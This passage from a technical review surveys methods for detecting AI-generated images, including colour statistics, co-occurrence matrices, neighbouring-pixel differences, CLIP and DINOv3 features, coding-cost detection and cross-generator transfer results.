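The colour cue did little better than guessing. McCloskey and Albright suspect that the network was part of the reason, since it was originally built to detect artificial blur and some of the real photographs may have been retouched. The exposure cue is more informative but still weak. It remains after rounding to whole grey levels, unlike the missing exact blacks that Valle and colleagues measured on MNIST. However, a photograph taken in soft, even light may also lack extreme pixels, and anyone can add them to a generated image by raising its contrast.

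### Hue and saturation

A generator can match the separate distributions of red, green and blue and still combine the three values wrongly. Suppose half the pixels in a photograph are dark grey, with red, green and blue all at 50, and the other half are light grey, with all three at 200. A generated image might have (50, 200, 50) in one half and (200, 50, 200) in the other. Each channel has the same histogram as in the photograph, but the generated image is green and magenta. A histogram of saturation, which measures how far a colour is from grey, reveals the difference.

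Li, Li and colleagues (2018) argue in *Detection of Deep Network Generated Images Using Disparities in Color Components* that generators are prone to such errors because they produce images in RGB, with no explicit constraint on how the channels relate. They compared faces from a WGAN-GP with real CelebA faces in three colour systems: RGB; HSV, which describes a colour by hue, saturation and brightness; and YCbCr, which separates brightness (Y) from two colour differences (Cb and Cr).

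For each colour component, one study separately averaged the histograms of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated faces. For each of 20,000 other faces, it then divided the histogram's distance from the real average by its distance from the generated average. The gap between the ratios for real and generated faces, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.06 for hue, saturation, Cb and Cr. It was below 0.02 for red, green, blue and the two brightness components, but 0.05 when red, green and blue shared one joint histogram.

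These gaps support the argument but are small. With a gap of 0.06, no rule based on the ratio alone could classify more than about 62% of single images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore built a detector that uses counts of neighbouring values to measure fine detail in the colour components.

### Co-occurrence matrices

A co-occurrence matrix keeps some of the information about position that a histogram loses, by counting pairs of neighbours. For an image I with rows m and columns n, the entry in row i and column j is the number of pixels with value i whose right-hand neighbour has value j:

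$$C_{i,j} = \#\{(m,n) : I(m,n) = i \text{ and } I(m,n+1) = j\}$$

Here is a 3×3 image with the grey levels 0, 1 and 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row contains two pairs. From top to bottom they are 0–0 and 0–1, 1–2 and 2–2, and 0–1 and 1–2, which gives this matrix:

| | Neighbour is 0 | Neighbour is 1 | Neighbour is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel is 0** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
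| **Pixel is 1** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Pixel is 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rearranging the same nine pixels into the rows 0 2 0, 2 0 2 and 1 1 1 leaves the histogram unchanged, with three pixels at each level. But the matrix now has a count of 2 for each of the pairs 0–2, 2–0 and 1–1, and zeros elsewhere. In photographs, most neighbouring pixels are similar, so the large counts lie near the diagonal. With 256 grey levels, the matrix is 256×256 for an image of any size.

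Li and colleagues subtracted neighbouring pixels from each other to suppress the scene, then counted runs of three differences, which gave 588 numbers per image. The method comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, where it works because hiding data slightly disturbs these counts. Their classifier was at least 99.89% accurate on GANs from its training data, and between 98.3% and 100% accurate on a GAN of the same design that they trained on a different collection of faces.

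For unknown generators, they fitted a model to real faces alone and flagged anything unusual. They did not train on one GAN design and test on another. With about 10% of real faces wrongly flagged, the model detected all DCGAN images. It detected 99.3% of WGAN-GP images at 128×128 pixels but only 51.5% at 64×64, so the colours of WGAN-GP, the better GAN, could pass as real in small images.

Nataraj, Mohammed and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting GAN generated Fake Images using Co-occurrence Matrices*, computed a co-occurrence matrix for each of the red, green and blue channels without filtering the images first, and gave all three matrices to a convolutional network. The network was 99.5% accurate when trained on CycleGAN images and tested on StarGAN images, and 93.4% accurate when trained on StarGAN and tested on CycleGAN.

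The StarGAN set contained 17,991 generated images and only 1,999 real ones, so a detector that labelled every image fake would have been 90% accurate. But at 99.5% accuracy, the detector made only about 100 errors. Even if all of them were on real faces, its accuracy on real faces would be about 95%, so it did transfer to StarGAN. However, StarGAN's generator is adapted from CycleGAN's, so the two are similar. Nataraj and colleagues also reported the best result from 50 rounds of training, so the figures may be too high.

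JPEG compression sharply reduced accuracy on CycleGAN images, to 74.5% at quality 95 and 64.5% at quality 75. Retraining on compressed images raised these figures to 93.8% and 87.3%.

Goebel, Mohammed and colleagues (2020), in *Detection, Attribution and Localization of GAN Generated Images*, added vertical and diagonal neighbours, which gave twelve matrices per image. They trained on four GANs at a time and tested on a fifth, using uncompressed patches of 128×128 pixels. The last column below shows the score for giving every image the more common label. The paper doesn't give the mix of real and generated images for this test, so that column assumes each test set had the same mix as the full dataset.

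| GAN left out of training | Accuracy (%) | Always giving the common label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GauGAN (also called SPADE) | 98.7 | 50 |
| StarGAN | 84.9 | 90 |
| StyleGAN | 82.7 | 65 |
| CycleGAN | 74.1 | 50 |
| ProGAN | 67.7 | 71 |

When all five GANs were in the training data, accuracy on such patches was 97.0%. The GauGAN result is strong evidence of transfer, but the StarGAN and ProGAN results may be no better than always giving the same answer. The CycleGAN figure is also well below the 93.4% that Nataraj and colleagues reported after training on StarGAN alone. Patch size probably doesn't explain the gap, because overall accuracy didn't improve when Goebel and colleagues used whole images.

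The detector also correctly labelled 94.6% of 100,000 faces from StyleGAN2, which it was not trained on. All of these images were generated, so the test does not measure how often the detector mislabels real images as generated. The same matrices distinguished the five GANs and real images from one another with 96.5% accuracy, so neighbouring pixels also carry traces specific to each GAN.

A detector can also combine colour and position in one count. The detector in *Detecting High-Quality GAN-Generated Face Images using Neural Networks* (2022) supplements the usual three matrices with three more that pair values across red and green, red and blue, and green and blue.

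### Differences inside small blocks

Twofold upsampling turns each internal value into a block of 2×2 pixels. A co-occurrence matrix mixes pairs inside these blocks with pairs that straddle two of them. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, keep to the blocks. Their neighbouring pixel relationships (NPR) are the differences between each pixel in a block and its top-left pixel:

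$$\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 102 \\ 101 & 104 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding 50 to all four pixels would not change the differences between them, so NPR discards overall brightness and much of the scene. A classifier then learns which patterns of differences are typical of generated images.

Immediately after nearest-neighbour upsampling, the four values in a block are equal and the differences are all 0. The learned filter that follows makes them unequal, but in a regular way. Suppose upsampling has turned the row a, b, c into a, a, b, b, c, c, and the filter has the weights p, q and r. It outputs pa + (q + r)b at the first b, (p + q)b + rc at the second, and pb + (q + r)c at the first c. The steps between these outputs are

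$$\text{inside the block: } p(b-a) + r(c-b), \qquad \text{between blocks: } q(c-b)$$

If a, b and c are 0, 10 and 20 and the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the step inside the block is 2 and the step to the next block is 8. The smooth slope becomes alternating small and large steps, which would appear in the spectrum as the copies that upsampling creates. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, both steps are 5, so the slope shows no trace of upsampling. Real generators usually apply further filters and nonlinear operations, but Tan and colleagues argue that the regularity persists because these filters are the same at every position.

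A small network trained on ProGAN images of cars, cats, chairs and horses was tested on images from 28 generators, including diffusion models. Its mean accuracy over 38 test sets was 92.2%, but it reached only 77.4% on Midjourney images and 80.7% on DALL-E images collected from Discord. The generators used various upsampling methods, so the result fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that a detector trained on nearest-neighbour upsampling, which ProGAN uses, transferred well to transposed convolution.

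The evidence that the 2×2 grid itself matters is weaker. Tan and colleagues also tried 3×3 blocks, which don't line up with twofold upsampling. Averaged over four choices of reference pixel for each block size, accuracy on the main GAN test was 90.6% with 2×2 blocks and 89.5% with 3×3 blocks. The detector may therefore be responding to local differences in general. Photographs can also contain a pattern that repeats every two pixels, because the colour filters on most camera sensors do.

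*FerretNet* (2025) attributes the close relationship between neighbouring pixels in photographs to the physics of light and matter, which is hard for generators to imitate. It measures how far each pixel is from the median of the pixels around it. *MLEP* (2025) keeps the upsampling explanation but measures the entropy, or disorder, of small groups of pixels at several image sizes. According to the survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), editing an image after generation can disrupt the relationships between nearby pixels. *Look Closer* (2026) cautions that such relationships "do not imply a universal signature", because camera processing, compression and resizing affect neighbouring pixels in both real and generated images.

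### Colour and local cues on newer generators

Colour errors still occur in newer generators, but their form varies. In *CoDA*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared 100,000 photographs with over 60,000 images from each of several GANs, diffusion models and other generators. The generated images had more sharply peaked colour histograms. The difference remained when the researchers generated matching versions of real images, so the choice of scenes can't fully explain it. They call colour distortion a recurring artifact whose exact form is "architecture-dependent rather than universal". In diffusion models, for example, a common cause of excessive saturation is guidance, a setting that makes the image follow its prompt more closely.

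*Chroma Clues* (Uhlenbrock, Cozzolino and Riess, 2026) proposes another cause. Many generators are trained with a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features that a pretrained network extracts from them. When Uhlenbrock et al. added equally strong noise to different components of a photograph, this loss rose far more for noise in brightness than for noise in colour. Training therefore does less to correct a generator's colour errors than its brightness errors. This could explain a trace in Stable Diffusion, whose decoder is trained with such a loss, but not in a GAN trained without one.

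Their detector combines several colour statistics. They trained it on 400 Stable Diffusion images and 400 photographs, and tuned it with 400 more images, some from Midjourney. It averaged 93.3% accuracy on seven diffusion generators and about 80% on another benchmark, Synthbuster. Its accuracy on Adobe Firefly images fell from 94.5% in the first test to 53.4% in the second. A cross-channel co-occurrence detector by Barni and colleagues fell from 97.8% to 49.8% on the same two sets of images. Both sets came from Firefly, so the trace must also depend on the version, the prompts or the handling of the files. The older colour features of Li and colleagues averaged only 39.3% on the seven generators, worse than guessing.

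*CHROMA* (Sotelo, Gardella and Musé, 2026) measured the correlation between colour channels in 7×7-pixel windows. Generators differed most clearly in RGB and in Lab, a colour system that separates lightness from colour. Giving a detector Lab correlations as well as pixels raised its AUC from 83.2% to 85.6% on average across 18 generators, and from 68.5% to 89.4% on StyleGAN2. But the AUC was 20.2% on DALL-E 3 and 3.8% on Firefly.

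Sotelo and colleagues suggest that the colours of these commercial generators are closer to those of photographs. But closer colours alone should bring the AUC near 50%. The AUC for Firefly is 3.8%, which means the detector separates Firefly images from photographs almost perfectly but ranks the photographs as more likely to be fake. Firefly images therefore still differ measurably from photographs, in the opposite direction from what the detector learned. Durall and colleagues found a similar reversal in the spectrum, where some generators had too much fine detail and others too little.

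The performance of local cues also varies between generators. In the comparison by Sotelo and colleagues, NPR had an AUC of 100% on ProGAN, 48.7% on DALL-E 3 and 32.1% on Firefly. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) reports that the entropy of co-occurrence matrices, a measure of how evenly the counts are spread, did not differ significantly between Midjourney images and real ones. *AIGI-26* (2026), a benchmark of 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, offers a harder test for cues such as NPR. It notes that artifacts are becoming less noticeable as generators change.

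### Reading the statistics from one image

A single image is enough to compute exposure shares, co-occurrence matrices, NPR and local colour correlations. Even a small 256×256 image has plenty of data for local statistics, with 65,280 horizontal pairs of neighbours and 16,384 blocks of 2×2 pixels. Detection is less reliable on smaller regions, especially after compression. With a mixture of JPEG qualities, the co-occurrence detector of Goebel and colleagues was 89.2% accurate on 256-pixel patches, 83.4% on 128-pixel patches and 78.1% on 64-pixel patches.

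The colour histograms in *CoDA* compare large collections of images, but a single photograph of a red wall would also have a sharply peaked histogram. To judge a single image, Jia and colleagues add random noise, round the colours to fewer levels, repeat this several times and average the results. Photographs tend to change less than generated images. A detector that combines this measurement with the pixels was 91.0% accurate across generators of photorealistic images, but 77.7% accurate across a wider range of images, including medical scans and flowcharts.

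Uhlenbrock and colleagues found that averaging colour residuals over 400 images gives a visible pattern for each generator. They also averaged the residuals over the 1,024 patches of 16×16 pixels in a single 512×512 image, and the best version of this statistic separated Stable Diffusion images from photographs with 99.4% accuracy. The photographs were JPEG files, whose 8-pixel grid lines up with the 16-pixel patches, so some of that accuracy may come from compression in the photographs.

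## The view that detectors should not depend on a generator's fingerprint

Colour errors, spectral peaks and differences between neighbouring pixels change from one generator to the next, and some reverse direction. Some researchers therefore conclude that a detector shouldn't learn any particular generator's trace. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) made this case in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* by examining how detectors trained on GAN images fail.

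### The real class as a sink

Ojha and colleagues tested a network that other researchers had trained on 360,000 ProGAN images and 360,000 photographs. Its accuracy on five generators absent from its training data was as follows:

| Accuracy (%) | CycleGAN | GauGAN | Latent diffusion | Guided diffusion | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 98.64 | 99.40 | 99.61 | 99.14 | 99.61 |
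| Generated images | 62.91 | 59.10 | 3.05 | 4.67 | 4.90 |

The last three generators aren't GANs, and the network labelled more than 95% of their images as real.

Ojha and colleagues plotted the internal features of a network trained to separate ProGAN images from photographs. ProGAN images formed one compact cluster, while photographs shared a second, looser cluster with latent diffusion images. They call the real class a "sink class" because it holds anything that lacks the trace of the training GAN. They argue that a regular pattern in the ProGAN images is enough to separate the training data, so the network doesn't have to learn what photographs have in common. StarGAN and CycleGAN images had a repeated pattern in their average spectra, but images from the two diffusion models did not.

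Zhang and colleagues' spectrum classifier failed even more sharply. After Ojha and colleagues retrained it on CycleGAN images, it was 99.9% accurate on CycleGAN and 99.7% accurate on StarGAN, a closely related generator. On all 17 other test sets, its accuracy was between 48.0% and 51.7%.

A badly placed threshold explains only part of the problem. When Ojha and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best threshold for each set, the ProGAN-trained network's average accuracy rose from 64.7% to 76.3%. On latent diffusion images it rose only from 51.3% to 63.2%, so the network's scores separated these images poorly.

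### Features from CLIP

Their alternative is to take features from a network that nobody trained to separate real images from fakes. They chose CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP's image network, with its weights frozen, turns each ProGAN image and photograph in the training set into a list of 768 numbers. It does the same for the picture under test. The detector then finds the nearest ProGAN image and the nearest photograph, measuring distance by the angle between the lists, and copies the label of whichever is nearer. With φ for the CLIP features, d for the distance, f for the ProGAN images and r for the photographs, the detector labels a picture x fake if

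$$\min_i d(\phi(x), \phi(f_i)) < \min_i d(\phi(x), \phi(r_i))$$

Suppose a diffusion image is 0.30 from the nearest ProGAN image and 0.33 from the nearest photograph. It isn't very close to either, but the detector labels it fake because the ProGAN image is closer. The network trained on ProGAN would probably have labelled it real, because it lacks ProGAN's pattern.

One variant takes the majority label among the nine nearest pictures. Another replaces the search with a linear classifier trained on the 768 numbers. The table compares both with the better of two versions of the fully trained network. All three used ProGAN as their only source of fakes, and the GAN column includes ProGAN itself.

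| Mean accuracy (%) | Six GANs | Eight test sets from diffusion models and DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| CLIP, nine nearest neighbours | 93.1 | 84.6 |
| CLIP, linear classifier | 95.3 | 82.0 |

The improvement makes the detector somewhat less accurate on photographs. On the latent diffusion test, the nine-neighbour version labelled 90.2% of generated images and 92.4% of photographs correctly, so it mistook about one photograph in 13 for a generated image.

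A control experiment kept CLIP's architecture but trained all of its weights on the ProGAN task. Average accuracy over the 19 test sets fell to 60.6%, and accuracy on latent diffusion images was 50.7%. The advantage therefore comes from keeping the pretrained features frozen rather than from CLIP's architecture. But freezing alone isn't enough, since frozen features from networks trained on ImageNet did much worse.

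Transfer also worked in the opposite direction. A linear classifier trained on latent diffusion images had a mean AP of 97.3% on GANs, compared with 60.2% for a fully trained network. These detectors still learn from one generator's images, so other generators' images must resemble them in some way that CLIP's features capture. Ojha and colleagues leave open what the resemblance is, but if it is a universal signature, it isn't specific to GANs.

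The method needs little data. In *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) found that a CLIP-based detector given only a handful of example images from one generator could also detect images from others, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v5 and Firefly. The original method did less well in later tests. After retraining on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it averaged 66.1% balanced accuracy on ten benchmarks in *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026).

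### Detection by coding cost

A detector can also be trained without generated images. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) built one from a lossless image coder, which compresses images without changing any pixel. The coder learns from photographs to predict each pixel's value, and it gives probable values shorter codes. Images whose statistics differ from those of photographs should therefore have unusual code lengths.

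The coder first halves the image's width and height three times by averaging blocks of 2×2 pixels. It then works back up, predicting each larger version from the smaller one. For every pixel x it outputs a probability P for each of the 256 possible values, given the context X, which consists of nearby pixels that it has already coded. The actual cost of the pixel and the cost expected in advance are

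$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\log P(x \mid X), \qquad H = -\sum_{k=0}^{255} P(k \mid X)\log P(k \mid X)$$

The score is the average of NLL − H over the image. Suppose that, for each of three pixels, the coder assigns probability 1/2 to the value 100, 1/4 to 101, and 1/8 each to 102 and 103. Encoding these values takes 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits respectively, so the expected length, H, is 1/2×1 + 1/4×2 + 1/8×3 + 1/8×3 = 1.75 bits per pixel.

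| Three pixels | Actual cost per pixel (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 102 | 2.00 | +0.25 |
| 103, 102, 103 | 3.00 | +1.25 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 1.00 | −0.75 |

If the predictions are right, the gap averages out to about 0 over a whole photograph. Subtracting the expected number of bits accounts for some scenes being harder to compress. In a patch of foliage, for example, the coder might give 16 values equal probability. Each value would then take 4 bits to encode, more than any pixel in the table, but the expected number of bits would also be 4, so the gap would be 0.

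Cozzolino and colleagues expected generated images to cost more than predicted. Many did, but images from GLIDE, a diffusion model, mostly cost less. The algebra allows both outcomes. If the generated pixels actually follow a distribution Q while the coder predicts P, the average gap is

$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the distributions and is never negative. But the total is negative if the generated pixels vary much less than the coder predicts, as in the last row of the table.

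The gap at full resolution separated real from generated images far better than the gaps at smaller sizes. The best score overall was the absolute difference between the gaps at full and half size. Its mean AUC over 30 test sets was 90.0%, compared with 88.4% for Ojha's CLIP detector and 89.4% for the best detector trained on generated images. The lowest results differed much more, at 65.1% for the coder, 36.4% for CLIP and 50.5% for the other detector.

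However, the results depend heavily on the choice of score. For GLIDE images tested against photographs from the RAISE collection, the AUC was 23.2% with the signed gap at full size, 89.4% with its absolute value and 65.1% with the score that performed best overall. Cozzolino and colleagues added the absolute values after noticing in preliminary experiments that some generated images had unusually low coding costs. Generated images therefore influenced the detector's design, although the coder was not trained on any.

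### Dependence on the real images

A model of real photographs can only describe the kinds it learned from. When Cozzolino and colleagues trained the coder on Open Images, the detector worked well if the real test images came from LAION, a collection of web images, but badly if they came from ImageNet. The AUC for GigaGAN was 93.4% against photographs from COCO and 68.1% against ImageNet, although the generated images also differed in size between these tests. Cozzolino and colleagues list another limitation, which is that strong compression or resizing can make a genuine photograph depart from the model.

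Choosing the training photographs carefully reduces the problem. A coder trained on COCO, with JPEG-compressed copies added, gave the best average results, even though COCO was the smallest of the three training collections. On LAION images, it did better than a coder trained on LAION. A single threshold was also nearly optimal for all six sources of real images, which wasn't true of the ten rival detectors.

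*Stay-Positive* (2025) argues for the opposite approach, in which a detector ignores the features of real images. A detector's last layer usually adds up features using positive weights, which count towards "fake", and negative weights, which count towards "real". *Stay-Positive* retrains this layer without negative weights, so only signs of generation affect the score and a quirk of the real training images can't make a fake look genuine.

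In *Stay-Positive*, an image should count as real if it has no artifacts from the generator of interest. Ojha and colleagues describe this behaviour as a failure. The rule suits someone checking whether a picture came from a known generator, but it gives little protection against an unknown one.

### Content, style and earlier exposure

A different objection is that a detector built on CLIP may learn the typical subjects or style of generated images, because CLIP's training on captions gives it features that describe what a picture shows and how it looks. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) compared detector scores with CLIP's ratings of qualities described in words. Cleaner, better composed and more technically polished pictures tended to get higher fake scores, while pictures with messier shooting conditions tended to get lower ones. These correlations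 don't prove that polish determined the scores.

Their transfer results make the objection more serious. When the training and test data came from the same collection, linear CLIP detectors had a mean AP of 0.96 on a benchmark consisting mostly of GANs and 0.92 on newer diffusion images. When a detector trained on the diffusion images was tested on the GAN benchmark, the mean AP fell to 0.42. Random scores would give about 0.5, since that benchmark has nearly equal numbers of real and generated images. A detector that had learned to treat polish as a sign of generation could score below chance in this way, because older GAN images are often less polished. Ojha and colleagues had reported 97.3% for transfer from diffusion models to GANs, but they used an older diffusion model and 800,000 training images rather than fewer than 10,000.

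Reducing the influence of content can improve detection. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) shuffled patches of each image, which breaks up the scene but preserves local detail. Of five detectors, only the one based on CLIP improved significantly. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) presents a detector designed to avoid relying on content. Trained only on ProGAN, it averaged 97.3% accuracy on the benchmark that Ojha and colleagues introduced. So general features contain useful evidence besides content, although a simple classifier may not make the best use of it.

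Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, tested the role of content by holding it fixed. They used a diffusion model to convert a photograph step by step into noise, then ran the model forwards to recreate the picture. Stopping the conversion early gave copies closer to the original. Copies that went through up to 60% of the full process kept the same content, but the detector gave high fake scores even to copies that went through only about 4%.

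The researchers also exchanged frequency bands between images and found that the evidence was mainly in the low and middle frequencies. This helps explain why such detectors still work after compression and resizing, which mostly remove fine detail. Subject matter can't be the main cue in this experiment, but style might still contribute, since a copy can show the same scene with slightly cleaner textures. Because all the copies came from diffusion models, the experiment can't show what GAN and diffusion images have in common.

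General-purpose networks may also have learned about generated images before anyone built a detector on them. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) points out that their training data come from the web, which contains more and more such images. Meta CLIP matched generated test images more strongly with "AI generated" (0.68) than with the other descriptions offered, as did its successor (0.83). The description "not trained for the task" is therefore less accurate for recent networks than it was for the original CLIP.

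Cozzolino and colleagues reply with results on two generators released in November 2025 and January 2026, which they consider too new for their images to have leaked into the training data. They trained only a linear classifier on top of DINOv3, a network that learns from images without captions, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and photographs. With the largest version of DINOv3, the AUC was 100% on both generators. Direct exposure can't explain this, but the network could still have learned from earlier generators' images what generated images tend to have in common.

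### FOX

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called FOX, which adapts DINOv3 slightly instead of leaving it frozen. Of its 360,000 generated training images, 98.4% come from Gemini 2.0 Flash and the rest from two other generators. Many of the images are edited photographs, which the generator redraws in full even when the edit is small.

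FOX keeps the original 307 million weights of DINOv3 fixed and adds about 3 million trainable weights inside DINOv3's layers. A separate classifier with 25 million weights combines the features from the last four layers into a verdict. A language model can then write an explanation, but it does not affect the verdict.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues chose DINOv3 after training the same classifier on frozen features from eight networks and testing it on five generators not used in training. The mean AUC was 98.8% for DINOv3, 88.1% for CLIP and 69.1% for V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos. DINOv3's AUC on BigGAN was 99.2%, although the training fakes included no GAN images. The researchers attribute DINOv3's success to its training, which favours similar features for altered versions of the same picture.

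The best network also depends on the detection method. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found CLIP clearly better than DINOv3 for a method based on small perturbations. The paper suggests that DINOv3 misses the fine frequency artifacts the method needs because it is insensitive to local changes.

The length of the adaptation also matters. Mean AUC on the same five generators fell from 98.8% with frozen features to 97.6% after a full pass through the training data. Choosing the stopping point with images like those in training lowered it further, to 95.0%. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues instead chose the stopping point with Chameleon, a separate collection of real and generated images, AUC rose to 99.7%. The declines fit Ojha's warning that training on one generator can damage general features, but the last result shows that a little training can also help. The drawback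 is that FOX needs labelled examples from outside its training distribution.

FOX had a mean AUC of 96.1% on 33 generators absent from the training data, compared with 91.6% for the best rival with the same training data and stopping rule. On the 14 generators released after December 2024, when Chameleon became public, FOX averaged 93.4% and the best rival 88.8%. Among these 14, FOX scored 90.7% on GPT-Image-2 and 97.3% on Nano Banana Pro. It also reached 99.8% on GigaGAN, so the cues it learned mainly from Gemini images carried over to a GAN.

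FOX failed worse on some generators than on others. On Adobe Firefly, its AUC was 90.0% but its accuracy at the fixed threshold was only 58.7%, so a new threshold would help. On FLUX.2 Klein, its AUC was 53.6%, which is close to chance, so no threshold could make it useful. DE-FAKE, an older detector that combines CLIP's image and text features, reached 86.5% on the same images, so they contained usable evidence that FOX missed.

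## Whether a detector trained on one GAN recognises others

Training a detector on one GAN and running it on images from another directly tests the competing views. The detector should succeed if there is a universal signature, fail if each GAN has its own fingerprint, and succeed only on GANs with similar layers if upsampling leaves the trace. In the earliest tests, detectors mostly failed.

### Near-chance transfer in 2018 and 2019

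Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2018), in *ForensicTransfer*, trained five existing detectors on one generator and tested them on another. Almost every result was above 97% on the generator used in training, but most were close to 50% on the unfamiliar one. The last column shows their own detector, also called ForensicTransfer.

| Trained on | Tested on | Five existing detectors, accuracy (%) | ForensicTransfer, accuracy (%) |
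|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | CycleGAN | 44.2 to 58.8 | 85.0 |
| CycleGAN | StyleGAN | 50.0 to 62.5 | 90.5 |
| StarGAN | Glow | 50.0 | 82.1 |

In the first two rows the subject of the pictures changed along with the GAN, which may explain some of the failures. It can't explain the last row, because StarGAN and Glow both edited celebrity faces. But Glow isn't a GAN, so that row is weaker evidence about differences between GANs.

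ForensicTransfer filters out the smooth content of an image and compresses what remains into 128 small feature maps, half reserved for real images and half for fakes. Training activates the correct half, suppresses the other, and makes the network rebuild its input from the active half. This discourages the network from keeping only the one clue that separates the training images. The filtering step mattered a great deal, which means much of the useful evidence was in fine detail. The version first trained on ProGAN exceeded 90% on CycleGAN after further training on just four CycleGAN images.

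The 85.0% on CycleGAN shows that the two GANs' images had something in common that the other five detectors missed. A failed transfer test therefore doesn't prove that two GANs share no trace, since the detector may not have learned it.

Xuan, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization of GAN Image Forensics*, used only 128×128-pixel images of faces. Their small network, trained on ProGAN, correctly labelled 95.8% of ProGAN faces but only 34.1% of WGAN-GP faces and 26.0% of DCGAN faces. Those older GANs produce cruder images, so the network can't have been relying on general image quality. Xuan and colleagues then blurred the training images, or added noise to them, to remove unstable fine detail and make the network learn other features. Accuracy on fakes rose by about 8 to 12 points, but the network still missed most of the unfamiliar ones.

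The upsampling view fits the results of Zhang and colleagues better. Their spectrum classifier trained on actual CycleGAN output, like the AutoGAN version, worked on StarGAN (100% accuracy) but not on GauGAN (50.3%). CycleGAN and StarGAN both have two transposed convolutions, while GauGAN has five nearest-neighbour layers. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tested detectors of generated faces in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, and their results suggested that such detectors weren't robust enough for practical use.

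### Twenty ProGANs and eleven test generators

In 2020, Wang, Wang and colleagues got much better transfer from an ordinary classifier in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, on 720,000 images. These came from 20 ProGANs, each trained on photographs of a different class of object, such as cats, buses or sofas. For each ProGAN, they used 18,000 generated images and 18,000 photographs from its training data. Ojha and colleagues later examined this detector's failures on diffusion images.

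Some versions of the classifier also learned from altered images, a technique called augmentation. In the main version, each training image had a 50% chance of being blurred and, independently, a 50% chance of being JPEG-compressed at a random quality between 30 and 100. The test images were unaltered.

The test set, ForenSynths, has images from 11 generators and an equal number of photographs from each generator's training data. Six are GANs, including ProGAN itself. CRN and IMLE turn a map of a scene's layout into a picture and have no discriminator. SITD brightens dark photographs, SAN enlarges small ones, and DeepFake swaps faces in videos. The last column below shows results for the AutoGAN classifier of Zhang and colleagues, which was trained on the spectra of simulated fakes.

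| AP (%) | No augmentation | Blur only | JPEG only | Blur and JPEG | AutoGAN spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 68.6 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 84.9 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 100 |
| StarGAN | 100 | 100 | 91.8 | 95.4 | 100 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 61.0 |
| CRN | 93.5 | 66.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 80.8 |
| IMLE | 90.3 | 66.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 75.3 |
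| SITD | 96.2 | 99.6 | 88.7 | 92.7 | 89.9 |
| SAN | 93.6 | 53.7 | 78.1 | 63.9 | 66.1 |
| DeepFake | 98.2 | 95.1 | 88.1 | 66.3 | 39.0 |
| Mean, with ProGAN | 90.1 | 84.4 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 76.5 |

Even without augmentation, AP was well above 50% on every unfamiliar generator, which is hard to reconcile with the strict view that GANs leave unrelated traces. With blur and JPEG augmentation, average AP over the five unfamiliar GANs rose from 83.9% to 95.4%.

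The mean AP over all 11 generators barely changed because gains on other generators were offset by falls from 93.6% to 63.9% on SAN and from 98.2% to 66.3% on DeepFake. SAN starts from a real photograph and adds only fine detail, which blur and compression remove. Wang and colleagues found no clear reason for the fall on DeepFake. Reducing the probabilities of blur and compression to 10% each was a compromise, giving an AP of 84.5% on BigGAN, 70.5% on SAN and 89.0% on DeepFake.

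AutoGAN's overall mean is far lower, at 76.5%, but on the five GANs alone it averages 82.9%, close to the 83.9% of the ProGAN detector without augmentation. Two of those five, CycleGAN and StarGAN, have almost the same generator design as AutoGAN. The comparison also reflects the amount of training data as well as the method, since Zhang and colleagues had only a few thousand training images.

StyleGAN2 came out as Wang and colleagues were finishing their study, and the lightly augmented detector reached 99.1% AP on it without retraining. This test was easy because StyleGAN2 descends from ProGAN and the test images showed cars, cats, churches and horses from LSUN, which also supplied the detector's training photographs.

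### Why blur, compression and variety help

The usual explanation for the effect of augmentation, which Xuan and colleagues had in mind, is that damaging a fragile pattern specific to ProGAN makes the network rely on more robust features. The augmented detector still had an AP of 100% on ProGAN images after blurring or compression, so such features exist.

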